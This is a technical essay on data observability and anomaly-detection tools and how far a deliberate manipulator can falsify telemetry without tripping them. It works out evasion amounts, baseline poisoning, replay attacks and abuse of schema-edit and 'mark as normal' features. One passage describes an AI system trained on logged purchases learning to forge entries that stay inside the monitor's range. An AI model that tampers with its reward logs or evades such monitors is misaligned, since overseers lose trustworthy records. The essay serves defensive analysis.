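# Data observability and anomaly detection against deliberate manipulation of telemetry

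## What these monitors watch and what an adaptive manipulator changes

Data observability is the continuous monitoring of a data pipeline, the chain of programs that carries records from their source to their users. Most of these records are telemetry, which a system produces automatically about its own operation or results, such as event logs, counters and sensor readings. Monitoring software compares new telemetry with past behaviour and raises an alarm when a table arrives late, has too few rows, changes its structure or contains unusual values. Data validation, a related practice, checks each new batch of data against stated rules before anyone uses it. *Data observability*, Soda's documentation for its own monitoring product, recommends monitoring for quick and broad coverage, and explicit tests for lasting reliability.

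Engineers built these tools to catch accidents, such as a bug, an outage, or a colleague renaming a column. They also had to allow for drift, which is gradual change without intent to deceive, such as a shop slowly gaining customers. A harder case is an adaptive manipulator, a party that falsifies the data it produces and adjusts the falsification to how the monitor responds. This may be a person whose pay depends on the reported count, or an AI system whose reward does. A monitor that is very good at finding bugs can still offer little protection against such a manipulator.

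### One purchase on its way to the dashboard

When a customer pays for a pair of shoes in an online shop, the web page or the shop's server creates an event, which is a small record with a name ("purchase"), a time, an order number and an amount. In the pipeline of Snowplow, a maker of event-collection software, programs called trackers send such events to a collector. The pipeline then checks each event against its schema (the agreed list of fields and the type of value each may hold), adds further information and loads the event into a warehouse, a large database for analysis. Events that fail the schema check go into a separate store. Snowplow describes the last stage, modelling, as joining the events with other data sets and aggregating them into smaller tables. GitLab's *Snowplow development guidelines* describe a similar path at a software company, from trackers on the website to a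 collector, a storage bucket, a Snowflake warehouse and finally Sisense, an analytics tool.

The shop's final table might hold one row per day, with the number of completed purchases and the revenue. A manager reads it on a dashboard. If an AI system chooses which products the shop shows, the shop's engineers may train that system on the same figures, with a logged purchase as the reward.

Falsification can enter this path at the source, in transit or in the stored table.

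At the source, a manipulator can easily make the program that creates events report a purchase that never happened. In an example from Google Analytics' developer documentation, a program reports an advertisement display with a single web request containing an account identifier, a secret key and a sender-supplied value of 3.99 dollars. Google's *Minimize duplicate key events with transaction IDs* explains that the service drops a second purchase with the same transaction ID. This catches a page that sends the same order twice, but a manipulator who invents orders can give each one a new ID.

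Someone who controls a machine between the tracker and the warehouse can alter, drop, delay or repeat events in transit. Someone with write access to the stored table can add rows or edit the daily total. Editing the total takes the least work, since one changed number replaces a hundred false events, but the total then no longer matches the underlying events. A consistency check, which tests whether several records of the same events agree, would expose the mismatch. A false event at the source creates no such mismatch, because every later table derives from it.

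### What the tools check

O'Reilly's *Monitoring and Anomaly Detection for Your Data Pipelines*, a textbook chapter for data engineers, groups monitoring under five headings. Freshness is the time since the last update, and volume is the number of rows. Schema covers the structure of the table. Distribution covers which values occur and how often, including the share that is missing. Lineage is the map of which tables feed which others, and it mostly helps an engineer trace an alarm to its cause.

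*Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (Papastergios, Ehrlinger and Gounaris, 2025) identifies 25 kinds of check in the source code of seven open-source tools: dbt Core, Deequ, Evidently, Great Expectations, Griffin, MobyDQ and Soda Core. Only Deequ had anomaly detection in its open code, though several vendors advertise it in their paid versions. *Evaluating Data Quality Tools* (Rehberger, Hütter and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these tools with the commercial products Informatica, Experian and Ataccama, and finds that none of the six uses a language model to judge the data itself. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) cites other commercial platforms, including Monte Carlo, IBM Databand and Acceldata.

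In *Zero-Scan Data Quality*, Verma, Rawat and colleagues (2026) counted the data quality rules in use at LinkedIn, about 15,000 from teams that produce data and 22,000 from teams that consume it. A little over a quarter of the rules test for missing values, 15% set bounds on the number of rows, and around a tenth check that values fall between a minimum and a maximum. Rules on sums, averages and similar aggregates make up 17% of the consumers' rules and 8% of the producers'.

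A false purchase passes nearly all of these checks. It has no missing fields, its amount is ordinary, and it adds one row to a table of thousands. Papastergios and colleagues give the example of a rule that a payment status must be "Completed", "Declined" or "Pending"; the false purchase has the status "Completed". Some checks also monitor for a change in the wrong direction. The alert in the O'Reilly tutorial fires when the share of missing values jumps, and the tutorial treats a sudden fall as hardly worth monitoring. This suits bugs, which tend to lose data, but fabricated records are usually complete, so they tend to lower that share.

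These rules test whether a record is plausible, so a competent forgery passes them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that nobody can score the accuracy of data without a reference to compare it with. To detect manipulation, that reference has to be an independent record of the same events, one that the manipulator cannot write to or influence. For the shoes, it might be the bank's own list of payments. Three of the seven open-source tools (dbt Core, Deequ and Griffin) can compare a table with a reference table value by value, but the comparison is useful here only if the reference is independent. Lineage is no substitute, because it traces what happened to a record and can be complete and accurate even when the recorded event is false.

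LinkedIn's monitoring system suits accidents, but it relies on the software that writes the data being honest. The system covers more than 200,000 tables, and much of its monitoring uses the row counts, missing-value counts and value bounds that the writing software stores with each file, without reading any rows. This cut the delay before a quality signal from 2–24 hours to a few minutes, with almost no overhead. But a party that controls the writing software could presumably falsify both the data and the statistics. The system also filters out writes by maintenance jobs, which would otherwise add noise, and it recognises these jobs by the identity of the writing application. A manipulator able to write under such an identity might therefore avoid triggering any anomaly signal. Verma and colleagues did not design for either possibility and had little reason to, since both incidents they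 describe in detail were accidents.

### The parts that detectors share

Detectors use very different mathematics, but each computes a statistic from the new data, such as today's number of purchases, and compares it with a baseline, the record of past behaviour. The detector raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a threshold, which sets the normal range around the baseline. The choice of threshold depends on the tolerated false-alarm rate, the share of unmanipulated batches or periods that trigger an alarm.

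Choosing a threshold means judging how many missed incidents to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. In the O'Reilly tutorial, a made-up table of planets has several gaps in its daily updates. An alarm for data more than one day old finds six incidents. Raising the limit to three days leaves four, and raising it to seven leaves only the two worst. The data can't determine which limit is correct.

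One of the simplest rules that Papastergios and colleagues found compares the mean of the new data, $\mu$, with the mean and standard deviation of reference data. It signals drift when

$$\mu > \mu_{ref} + n\,\sigma_{ref} \quad \text{or} \quad \mu < \mu_{ref} - n\,\sigma_{ref},$$

where the user picks $n$. Control engineers use a close relative for physical plants. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, start from the residual $r_k$, the difference at time $k$ between the reported value and the value that a model predicts, and raise an alarm when

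$$\lVert r_k \rVert \ge \delta_r + \delta_\alpha.$$

Here $\delta_r$ covers the residual expected in normal operation. The designer first decides what false-alarm rate $\alpha$ is tolerable, then chooses $\delta_\alpha$ so that the threshold keeps the rate at or below $\alpha$.

Suppose the shop averages 1,000 purchases a day with a standard deviation of 50, and the counts follow a bell curve. (Real business data rarely does; a shop that closes on Sundays has a zero every week.) With $n = 3$, the normal range runs from 850 to 1,150, and false alarms occur on 0.27% of days, or about once a year. With $n = 2$, the range narrows to 900 to 1,100, and false alarms occur about every three weeks. Either rate is tolerable for one table. For 200,000 tables with one such check each, the first setting gives about 540 false alarms a day and the second about 9,100. Somebody has to investigate them because,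 as Soda concedes, an anomaly suggests a problem without confirming it. Operators with many tables therefore have good reason to keep the range wide.

A wider range also increases the undetected gain, which is the most that a manipulator can add to a measured result over a period without raising an alarm. Suppose a manipulator sees the honest count each evening before the monitor does. With $n = 3$, topping the count up to 1,150 every day adds about 150 purchases a day, or 4,500 in a month, which inflates the result by 15%. With $n = 2$, the manipulator can still add 3,000. A manipulator who cannot see the honest count has to leave a margin. Adding a flat 50 a day yields only 1,500 over the month, and even with $n = 3$ it carries roughly an even chance of at least one alarm, because the honest count is already high on some days. Undetected gain therefore depends on what the manipulator can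 see as well as on the monitor. A second detector that tracks day-to-day variation would flag a count of exactly 1,150 every evening, and imitating honest variation would reduce the manipulator's gain.

Topping up the count is a form of evasion, which means falsifying data so that an existing detector classifies it as normal. Baseline poisoning means feeding a detector altered data so that the baseline it learns shifts in the manipulator's favour. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), makes the same distinction for attacks on machine learning generally, between altering a trained model's inputs and altering its training data. When a monitor relearns its range from recent history, a single altered count can do both. A count of 1,150 passes today's check and then, as part of the history, raises tomorrow's range, so the daily gain may have no fixed ceiling. Fixed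 limits avoid this, but someone must revise them whenever the business genuinely grows.

### A bug does not respond to the monitor

Teixeira and colleagues put the difference between a fault and an attack into their equations. A fault is an unknown signal, $f_k$, that disturbs the plant. An attack is the output of a policy:

$$a_k = g(\mathcal{K}, \mathcal{I}_k).$$

The term $\mathcal{K}$ stands for what the adversary knows in advance about the plant, its controller and its anomaly detector, and $\mathcal{I}_k$ stands for the data gathered up to time $k$. A physical attack can enter the plant at the same point as a fault and push it in the same direction, but the adversary chooses the size of the attack with the detector in mind.

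This undermines the usual way of judging a monitor, which is to replay old incidents and count how many it would have caught. In one LinkedIn incident, an old data flow set every record in an important table to "inactive" and dropped about 3% of the rows, affecting 17 downstream applications. Verma and colleagues argue that their monitoring would have revealed the problem within minutes. That is believable, and it is decent evidence that the monitoring would catch the next bug, but poor evidence that it would catch a person who, unlike a bug, can adapt to the monitoring by removing the same rows a few at a time.

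How much a manipulator can do depends first on knowledge. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know almost nothing but may be able to submit inputs and observe the results, with many grey-box cases in between. For the shop's monitor, four items of knowledge matter:

- The statistic. A manipulator who knows that the monitor counts purchases per day, and ignores purchases per customer, can pile all the false orders onto a few accounts.
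- The threshold, which gives the exact stopping point.
- The history. Anyone with a year of daily counts can estimate the normal range without inside help. It is also possible to copy an honest stretch of data and send it again. Teixeira and colleagues call this a replay attack, and it requires no understanding of the system, only the ability to record data and to insert it.
- Alarm outcomes. A manipulator who learns when alarms go off can raise the count a little each day until one does, then step back. Each attempt risks an investigation, though perhaps not a serious one where staff have grown used to false alarms.

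How much of the data a manipulator controls matters as much. Someone who controls one record can add one sale, which is worthwhile only if that sale is large. Someone who controls one column, such as the order amount, can raise revenue substantially, but the number of orders stays the same and the average order value rises, so a check on the relation between columns may detect the manipulation. Someone who controls several sources can make the purchase event, the stock count and the delivery log agree. Consistency checks among those sources then pass, and detection depends on an independent record that the manipulator can't alter.

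AI systems are relevant here because companies can train them on business results. In reinforcement learning, as NIST defines it, an agent interacts with an environment and learns a policy that maximises its reward. If the reward is the logged count of purchases, a false purchase raises it as much as a real one. If the system can affect the log in any way, for example because it records the outcome of its own sales conversations, training can reinforce false entries even if no one plans to deceive. Training can also adapt the false entries to the monitor. If engineers discard every batch that sets off an alarm, only false entries within the normal range are still rewarded, so the system learns to produce those.

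## Google's and Amazon's data checks: written rules and distribution distances

Google and Amazon have each published the design of the software that checks data before it reaches their machine-learning models, and both have released open-source versions. The rules are explicit enough to calculate how much false data would pass. The amount can be large for a single batch of events, mainly because a small tolerance for the whole batch can allow a very large percentage change in how often a rare value, such as a purchase, appears.

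### Google's schema and the edits people accept

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that hundreds of Google's product teams use to check several petabytes of data a day. Data arrives in batches, for instance daily. For every column in a batch, one program computes how many records have a value, which values occur, and how often. A second program compares these statistics with a schema and raises an alert for every mismatch. A third generates artificial records that fit the schema and runs the model's training code on them. This exposes hidden assumptions in the code, which may, for example, take the logarithm of a number that the schema allows to be negative.

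Google's schema lists fields and their types and also sets rules for the data in each field. The guide to the open-source version of the system, which is part of Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, gives the example of a column called "payment_type". This column must contain text, have exactly one value per record, be present in every record, and take its values from a fixed list. If a batch contains "Prcard", which is not on the list, the tool reports the unexpected value and the share of the data it affects, which is under 1% in the guide's example.

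Writing such rules for hundreds of columns is tedious, so the tool can infer a first schema from existing data. In TensorFlow's description, this schema is "best-effort" and people should review it. Review also matters for manipulation, because a schema inferred from data that is already false will define false values as normal.

After an alert, a person can repair the data or change the schema. Google's system makes changing the schema easy by suggesting an edit, such as adding the new value to the list, for the person to accept. In the open-source tool, the same edit takes one line of code. This is sensible when nobody is manipulating the data, because businesses introduce new payment types and a schema that isn't updated soon produces false alarms.

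A manipulator can also exploit this. Suppose someone starts sending the shop false purchases with the payment type "Voucher", in 0.5% of records. The alert is the same as if the shop had really launched vouchers, so the engineer on duty may well accept the edit, which permanently silences this alert. The list fixes which values may occur but doesn't limit how often, so the manipulator can send more vouchers the next day, and only a separate check on frequencies might detect the increase. The effect resembles baseline poisoning, except that a person makes the final change. TensorFlow recommends keeping the schema under version control, which at least preserves a history of the edits for a later investigation. But the engineer needs evidence from outside the batch, such as information from the payments team, to tell the two cases apart at the time.

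Zinkevich and colleagues also studied more than 700 production pipelines. Over 30 days, the most common alert was for a column that was in the data but not in the schema, which occurred in about a tenth of the pipelines. Unlisted values and missing columns came next, each in about 6% of pipelines. Teams fixed roughly two thirds of the cases with new columns or unlisted values, and about half of those with missing columns. This is good evidence that engineers find the alerts worth acting on. The researchers could count only alerts, so they could not measure how much false data passed the checks.

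### How far two distributions may differ

A schema check covers one batch. Google's system also compares training data, the records a model learns from, with serving data, the records it receives in use. Engineers want the two to match because a model trained on one kind of data may do badly on another.

The system makes this comparison in two ways. One is a join by key: the software pairs each training record with the serving record that has the same identifier, then compares them column by column. The other ignores individual records and compares how often each value occurs. If $p_i$ is the share of value $i$ in one data set and $q_i$ its share in the other, the distance is

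$$d_\infty(p,q) = \max_i |p_i - q_i|,$$

the largest change in share for any single value. Mathematicians call this the L-infinity distance. TensorFlow's tool uses the same measure for drift between consecutive batches, such as two days of training data. It applies only to columns with distinct categories. For numeric columns the tool offers the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which combines differences across the whole distribution into one number.

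Zinkevich and colleagues chose $d_\infty$ partly because product teams can understand it. A team can decide to let each value's share of the total change by up to one percentage point, but few people know what limit to set on a more abstract distance. An alert also includes the value that changed most, which gives the engineer a place to start. In TensorFlow's example, the distance is 0.0436, above the threshold of 0.01, and the value that changed most is "Cash". If that value were −1, the likely cause would be a failing program that fills in a default.

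The obvious alternative was the chi-square test, a standard test of whether two sets of counts could come from the same distribution, but Google rejected it as too sensitive on large data. When Zinkevich and colleagues altered 10,000 of 100 million data points, or 0.01%, the test flagged the change in 7 of 10 trials. Few teams would want an alert for so small a change. The same change moves $d_\infty$ by at most 0.0001, a hundredth of the 1% tolerance.

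The formula explains the sensitivity. In its simplest form, with the old shares $p_i$ taken as known and $n$ records in the new batch, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = n \sum_i \frac{(q_i - p_i)^2}{p_i}.$$

For a given difference in shares, the statistic grows in proportion to $n$ while the alarm threshold stays the same, so with enough records any difference becomes statistically significant. The test assumes that honest batches differ only by chance, but real ones also differ for reasons such as rain or a newsletter going out. Google needed a measure of how large a change is, and a tolerance wide enough for ordinary changes. A manipulator can then alter the data without raising an alarm, as long as the change stays within that tolerance.

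### Amazon's unit tests for data

*Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) applies to data the idea of unit tests, which are small automatic tests of whether a piece of code does what it should. The paper's system, released as Deequ, lets users state constraints such as "this column has no missing values" and translates each one into a metric and a condition on that metric.

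For a column $c$ in a data set $D$ of $N$ records, for instance, completeness is

$$\frac{|\{d \in D : d(c) \neq \text{null}\}|}{N},$$

and the constraint that the column must be complete becomes the condition that this fraction equals 1. In the paper's example, a log of video viewings, the titles pass this test. A rule that every priority must be "hi" or "lo" fails, since only 83.3% of the records comply, and so does a uniqueness rule, with a value of 0.9967. Users can also constrain averages, correlations between columns, or the mix of values in a column. Deequ calculates many of these metrics together in one pass over the data. As new records arrive, it updates them from stored intermediate results without reading the old records again.

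Deequ can look for anomalies in the history of stored metrics. One of its algorithms, OnlineNormal, flags values more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean, and updates its estimates of the mean and variance as new values arrive. In the video example, the metric is the number of records added, with a warning at three standard deviations and an error at four. If the counts follow a bell curve, an honest batch causes an error about once in 16,000 batches, or once in 43 years of daily batches, so an error is a safe reason to stop the pipeline. A batch between three and four standard deviations from the mean causes only a warning, which helps only if someone follows it up. Schelter and colleagues note that metrics with trends or seasonal patterns may need other algorithms, which users can plug in.

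Deequ also suggests constraints from a sample of the data, and Schelter and colleagues leave it to a person to select and validate them. In their tests, Deequ derived a list of ten permitted languages from a tenth of a data set on 5,180 Twitter users. The list covered 99.1% of the remaining records but missed rare languages such as Turkish and Hungarian. Deequ also suggested that every user's number of posts must be unique, which held for only 64% of the values, though a second model trained on column names would have rejected that rule. Legitimate data therefore breaks suggested rules quite often, and an engineer who has added Turkish and Hungarian to a list has some reason to add the next unknown value too.

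### Errors in code

Neither paper specifies an adversary. Zinkevich and colleagues expect a batch to be consistent because a single run of code generates it. In their opening example, an engineer tidies up some code and introduces a bug that sets a value to −1 for part of the data. The model keeps working, but less accurately, and the bad records later become training data. Schelter and colleagues list similar causes: bugs, data loss, new service deployments, and changes in what a column means.

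In one example in the Deequ paper, Schelter and colleagues imagine a team that trains a model on Reddit discussions and wants to avoid trolling. They had Deequ calculate the average daily "controversiality" of posts on each discussion board and warn when it rose more than three standard deviations above its previous mean. Some boards showed clear spikes that coincided with many deleted user accounts, so trolling is a plausible explanation. The trolls had no reason to keep the daily average low, so the experiment shows that such a check can find bad behaviour by people who are not trying to evade it.

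The focus on bugs also determines what gets checked. *Deequ*, a shorter paper by Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues, works through a made-up case in which a model predicts clicks on film trailers. A trailer must last between 30 and 300 seconds, a rule that catches a colleague's accidental switch to milliseconds. The mix of genres must resemble the mix in the training data. The column that records whether the user clicked must be complete and contain only true or false, but no rule limits how often it is true. Someone paid per click, or an AI system rewarded for clicks, could set every entry to true and pass every check. The Deequ library could easily check the share of clicks too, but the example had no need for this, since an accident is more likely to damage a duration or a genre than to produce clicks in someone's favour.

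### Nine thousand extra purchases

In a larger version of the shoe shop example, with a million events a day, a manipulator with access to the event log relabels 9,000 page views as purchases.

| Event type | Yesterday | Today, after relabelling | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page view | 900,000 (90.0%) | 891,000 (89.1%) | −0.9 points |
| Added to basket | 80,000 (8.0%) | 80,000 (8.0%) | 0 |
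| Purchase | 20,000 (2.0%) | 29,000 (2.9%) | +0.9 points |

The distance $d_\infty$ is 0.009, which is within the 1% tolerance, so the check raises no alert even though the number of purchases has risen by 45%. The check applies the same limit of one percentage point to page views and purchases. That is a small change for page views but equals half of all purchases.

The manipulator could still be caught. If the honest share of purchases rises by 0.2 points on the same day, the total change is 1.1 points and the alert fires, with "purchase" as the value responsible. Relabelling 5,000 events would be safer and still add 25%. Because the drift check compares each day with the one before, a false day that passes becomes the reference for the next, so the manipulator could repeat small shifts.

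The chi-square test would have caught the 9,000. With yesterday's shares as the expectation, the statistic is about 4,140, and the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 6. But a genuine shift of just 0.1 percentage points from page views to purchases gives about 51. On data like this, the test would fire nearly every day, and staff would soon ignore it.

Most other checks in the two systems do no better, at least as their papers and guides set them up:

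- The number of records is still one million, so OnlineNormal on batch size finds nothing unusual.
- "Purchase" is a permitted value. A rule that every purchase must have an order number and an amount would expose a careless manipulator, but a careful one fills in the fields and gives each false order a new number.
- Deequ can train a model to predict one column from the others and warn when the predictions get worse. In the example by Schelter and colleagues, a model predicts a product's brand with a score of up to 99.5%, and the warning is set at 97%. If a model predicted event types equally well, 9,000 wrong labels in a million would lower its score by roughly one point, too little for a warning at that level.

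Engineers who suspected this fraud could guard against it much better with the same software by running OnlineNormal on the share of purchases. If that share has averaged 2.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, today's 2.9% is nine standard deviations above the mean, and the check reports an error. If the standard deviation is 0.3 points, 2.9% lies exactly on the limit of three standard deviations and causes no warning. The protection depends on how steady honest sales have been. Even in the steady case, a fraudster could add almost 3,000 false purchases, or 15% of the honest count, and stay just below the limit.

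They could also compare purchases with additions to the basket. That ratio has jumped from 25% to 36%, and to hide the jump the manipulator would have to relabel more page views as basket events. Or they could split the data by country, since TensorFlow's tool can calculate separate statistics for each one. If all 9,000 false purchases came from a country with 100,000 events, the purchase share there would rise by nine points. If they were spread evenly over all countries, each country's share would rise by only 0.9 points and the data would pass again. These checks force the manipulator to do more work or forge less, but they don't establish whether a given purchase took place.

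The join by key comes closer. Suppose the shop keeps two records of each event, one in the web server's log and one in the training table, and the manipulator has altered only the table. Pairing the records by event number reveals 9,000 events that are page views in one and purchases in the other. The check needs no tolerance for ordinary business changes, because a busy day alters both records alike. Some mismatches will have honest causes, such as late corrections, but even a single altered event is visible in principle, so the manipulator can no longer hide the falsification completely by making it smaller.

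The join fails when the manipulator alters both records, or alters the event before the shop copies it. Google's two data sets are also less separate than they may appear, since serving data often becomes training data later. A join between them finds a program that processes the same event in two different ways, the kind of bug Google built it for. It is no substitute for an independent record such as the bank's list of payments. (Even several separate measurements can agree on something false if one party controls enough of them, as power-grid engineers have found.)

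### The tools in 2026

Google's open-source tool has changed little recently. As of March 2026, the *tensorflow-data-validation* page on piwheels, a Python package index, listed version 1.17.0, released in June 2025, as the newest. The notes for *TFX 1.17.0 Release*, a March 2026 update to the larger platform that the tool belongs to, list fixes to the build process and dependencies but no major new features.

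Amazon's tool is developing faster. Version 3.0.3 of *deequ*, listed in Sonatype's public library of Java software, includes the rule language of AWS Glue, Amazon's commercial data service. Release notes collected by ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, show that functions for comparing one data set with another were added gradually. Version 2.0.14, from March 2026, added support for two such comparisons in the rule language, according to the software download site SourceForge (2026). One tests whether two tables have the same number of rows, a test the relabelled purchases would pass. The other, referential integrity, tests whether the values in one table also occur in another. The shop could use it to look up every order number among the bank's payments, and the 9,000 invented numbers would fail unless the manipulator can write to the payment table.

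Amazon is also moving away from hand-written thresholds. In August 2026 it announced a further extension of anomaly detection in Glue for customers in China. According to Amazon Web Services' *Amazon Glue Data Quality now supports anomaly detection* (2026), the service forecasts each statistic from its past values and flags unexpected ones without explicit limits. It can also store its forecasts and their confidence bounds in tables that users can query. These tables help engineers understand an alarm, but a manipulator with permission to read them would no longer have to estimate the normal range.

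## Monitors that learn a normal range from history

Amazon's forecasts replace limits that engineers would otherwise write by hand. Microsoft has published a detailed account of how software can derive such limits from a pipeline's past runs. In *Auto-Validate by-History*, Tu, He and colleagues (2023) point out that a large company may run thousands of recurring pipelines with hundreds of columns per table, far too many for anyone to write good rules for. But if a pipeline has always produced exactly 50 rows, one for each US state, a run with 10 rows is very probably broken, and a program can detect this by comparing the new row count with past ones.

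Anyone who can read the history a monitor learns from can also estimate how far the data can move before the monitor raises an alarm. When the unmanipulated data roughly follows a bell curve, that distance depends far more on the data's normal variation than on the false-alarm rate the engineers choose.

### From past runs to rules

Microsoft's system handles one column at a time. For every past run, it calculates many metrics, such as the number of rows, the share of missing values, the number of distinct values, the mean and the sum. It also measures how much each run's values differ from those of the previous run, using $d_\infty$ (the measure in Google's drift check) and several other distances.

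Each metric then has a history with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. A candidate rule requires the next value to lie within a distance $\beta$ of the mean. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, limits how often honest data can break such a rule:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} \le \left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

In an example from the paper, the share of filled-in values averages 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.01. A band from 0.85 to 0.95 extends five standard deviations each way, so unmanipulated data falls outside it at most 4% of the time. Widening the band to 0.80–1.00 lowers that limit to 1%.

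For counts and averages, the system uses a tighter limit based on the normal distribution, the bell curve that sums of many independent quantities tend to follow. It sets only an upper limit on distances between runs, because Tu and colleagues reason that a batch unusually similar to the previous one is no cause for concern. That is sensible for accidental errors, but an attacker who replays yesterday's genuine rows produces a distance close to zero, which an upper limit never flags.

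Many metrics also grow over time or follow a weekly pattern. The system tests for this and, where necessary, uses the differences between runs. For example, row counts of 100,000, 103,000 and 105,000 become differences of 3,000 and 2,000. Comparing each Monday with the previous one removes the weekly pattern. The rule then limits the size of each difference, not the level of the metric.

This produces hundreds of candidate rules per column, and using them all would cause too many false alarms. To choose among them, the system damages copies of the column in 60 ways and records which copies each rule catches. If $R(Q_i)$ is the set of damaged copies caught by rule $Q_i$, and $\delta$ is the false-alarm rate that the user will tolerate, the task is to find the set of rules $S$ that solves

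$$\max_S \left|\bigcup_{Q_i \in S} R(Q_i)\right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{Q_i \in S} \text{FPR}(Q_i) \le \delta,$$

where FPR is the upper limit on each rule's false-alarm rate. Adding up the rates is cautious, since two rules may well raise a false alarm on the same batch. Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so the system repeatedly picks the rule that catches the most additional copies per unit of false-alarm rate. This guarantees at least 32% of the best possible catch. The final sets are small, with a median of three rules for numeric columns and two for categorical ones.

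The choice of damage therefore determines which rules survive. Tu and colleagues took ten types of error from the literature on data quality:

- values from a neighbouring column, as after a shift in the table's structure
- a change of unit, which multiplies numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000
- upper case in place of lower case, or the reverse
- more missing values
- twice or ten times as many rows, or only 50% or 10% of them
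- a biased sample containing only the highest or lowest values
- random replacement, insertion or deletion of characters (three separate types)
- extra spaces

None of these resembles a modest increase made for someone's benefit. In the shop with 1,000 purchases a day and a standard deviation of 50, the mildest change in volume is a halving to 500, ten standard deviations below the mean. A band of nine standard deviations, from 550 to 1,450, would catch all four changes in volume and practically never raise a false alarm. A band of three would catch no more of them and would use up some of the tolerated false alarms. If the candidates include such wide bands, nothing in the procedure favours a narrower one, and the rule on row counts would let through 450 false purchases a day. Engineers worried about fraud could change this quite easily by adding copies with 5% or 10% more purchases to the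 list of damage.

### The test on 2,000 columns

Tu and colleagues followed 1,000 numeric and 1,000 categorical columns from Microsoft's production pipelines through 60 consecutive runs. In each test, the system received 30 past runs and classified the next batch. They measured precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of bad batches that cause an alarm).

To count false alarms, they ran 60,000 tests, each on the real next batch, and treated any alarm as false. To measure recall they needed bad batches, but documented incidents were scarce, so they created their own. In one benchmark they replaced the next batch with a similar column from elsewhere in Microsoft's data, 40,000 times. In another they injected the ten types of error.

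When Tu and colleagues plotted precision against recall, their Microsoft system outperformed more than 20 alternatives on both benchmarks. Deequ and Google's tool, with recommended settings, had high precision but low recall because their fixed defaults don't adapt to each pipeline. The Microsoft system's actual false-alarm rate stayed below the target. Four weeks of history gave the best precision, but one week gave competitive results. The system also caught all three past incidents that data engineers had pointed out, including a daily file that was 21 kilobytes instead of the usual size of about 4.

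This is strong evidence that the method catches accidents. The benchmark with injected errors is somewhat circular, since the same ten types of error guided the choice of rules, but the benchmark with swapped columns avoids this problem. Neither benchmark included errors that adapted to the monitor. The system was worst at detecting small random changes to individual characters, which hardly alter a column's distribution. A manipulator who knows this would prefer small changes.

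The method also assumes that the past runs are free of errors. Tu and colleagues justify this by noting that engineers usually check the first few runs by hand, and they found no problems when they inspected 100 of the columns. Manual checks might well miss plausible false records, and data falsified from the first run would already be part of the baseline.

### Alarms that engineers stop reading

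Microsoft's system sets a strict false-alarm limit because engineers lose confidence in a tool that is often wrong. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports such a case at Meta, where engineers eventually abandoned an earlier validation tool that required them to tune alarm thresholds by hand. Many looked after pipelines with columns that other people had created, so they had little basis for choosing a threshold. In interviews, they said they wanted a tool that caught most failures, but they would ignore its alarms if too few were right. A false alarm at Meta also stops a newly trained model from going into use, and the old one soon becomes outdated.

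GATE, a system by Shankar and colleagues, summarises each day's data and compares the summary with those of earlier days. For every column, it calculates six statistics, including the mean, the share of filled-in values and the number of distinct values, and measures how many standard deviations each is from its average over the past week. It then groups columns that tend to move together and averages the deviations within each group. It raises an alarm when today's averages are too far from those of the most similar earlier days. Because GATE compares each day with individual past days, a quiet Sunday can match the previous Sunday and cause no alarm.

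The researchers tested GATE on two of the company's recommendation systems, each with about a month of data and at least 20,000 columns. They set every method's threshold so that it caught 90% of the bad days. GATE's precision was 2.9 times that of an earlier nearest-neighbour method on one data set and 1.3 times on the other, or 2.1 times on average. Higher precision means fewer false alarms, which the engineers had asked for. But the test was small, with about two months of data in total, and around half of the days in the second data set were bad, which makes high precision easier to reach.

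Grouping the columns reduces false alarms because one odd column no longer triggers an alarm. GATE can still detect an accident such as an audio bug in an app, which usually disturbs many related columns at once, but a manipulator may need to change only one. In a group of 50 columns that follow a bell curve, the average deviation on an ordinary day is about 0.8 standard deviations. Moving a single column by ten standard deviations raises the group's average only to about 1.0, which is probably too little to trigger an alarm.

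The definition of a bad day also fits accidental failures better than deliberate manipulation. Shankar and colleagues counted a day as bad if the model's prediction error rose, its predicted probabilities became unreliable, or clicks fell sharply. An unexplained rise in clicks did not count as a failure in itself, although someone faking clicks for payment would cause one.

### How commercial monitors set their bands

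*Anomaly detection*, a guide from the commercial monitoring service New Relic, describes a forecast with a band around it. The forecast uses one to four weeks of history and gives more weight to recent data. The band is wider for noisier metrics. The software looks for patterns that repeat within a week, such as a nightly batch job, and users can also specify an hourly, daily or weekly cycle.

Two further settings reduce false alarms but also make manipulation harder to detect. Users can restrict alarms to only rises or only falls, and New Relic suggests watching only for falls in throughput (the amount of work a system handles), because sudden rises are common. A team that watched only for falls in purchases would never get an alarm about invented ones. Users also choose how long a metric must stay outside the band before it triggers an alarm. If they choose five minutes, a burst of false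 purchases that lasts four minutes causes no alarm, however large it is.

The documentation page *Anomaly Detection* describes how users of DataHub, a commercial data platform, can choose how many days of history the model learns from and exclude holidays or maintenance periods. The software can evaluate data by day or week, so it can learn that Mondays are busier. For individual columns, a feature still in public testing learns ranges only for counts of missing, empty, zero, negative and unique values. A false purchase with an ordinary amount would change at most the count of unique values. For other quantities, such as the share of visitors who buy, users can write a database query and have the software learn a range for the result.

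DataHub's users can also correct the model. "Mark as Normal" adds a flagged value to the training data so that the model stops flagging similar ones. "Train as new Normal" goes further and excludes all data before the flagged value from training. These options are useful when a business really has changed, but a manipulator can exploit them. If a manipulator invents a sales campaign to explain a flagged value, an engineer who believes the story can exclude all the genuine earlier data with one click.

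Soda offers similar feedback and sensitivity settings, and can load up to a year of past metrics so monitoring starts with a baseline. The company reports 70% better accuracy than Prophet, Facebook's forecasting tool, on hundreds of its own test data sets with known quality problems. Soda is making this claim about its own product, and does not mention deliberate evasion.

### What a low false-alarm rate costs

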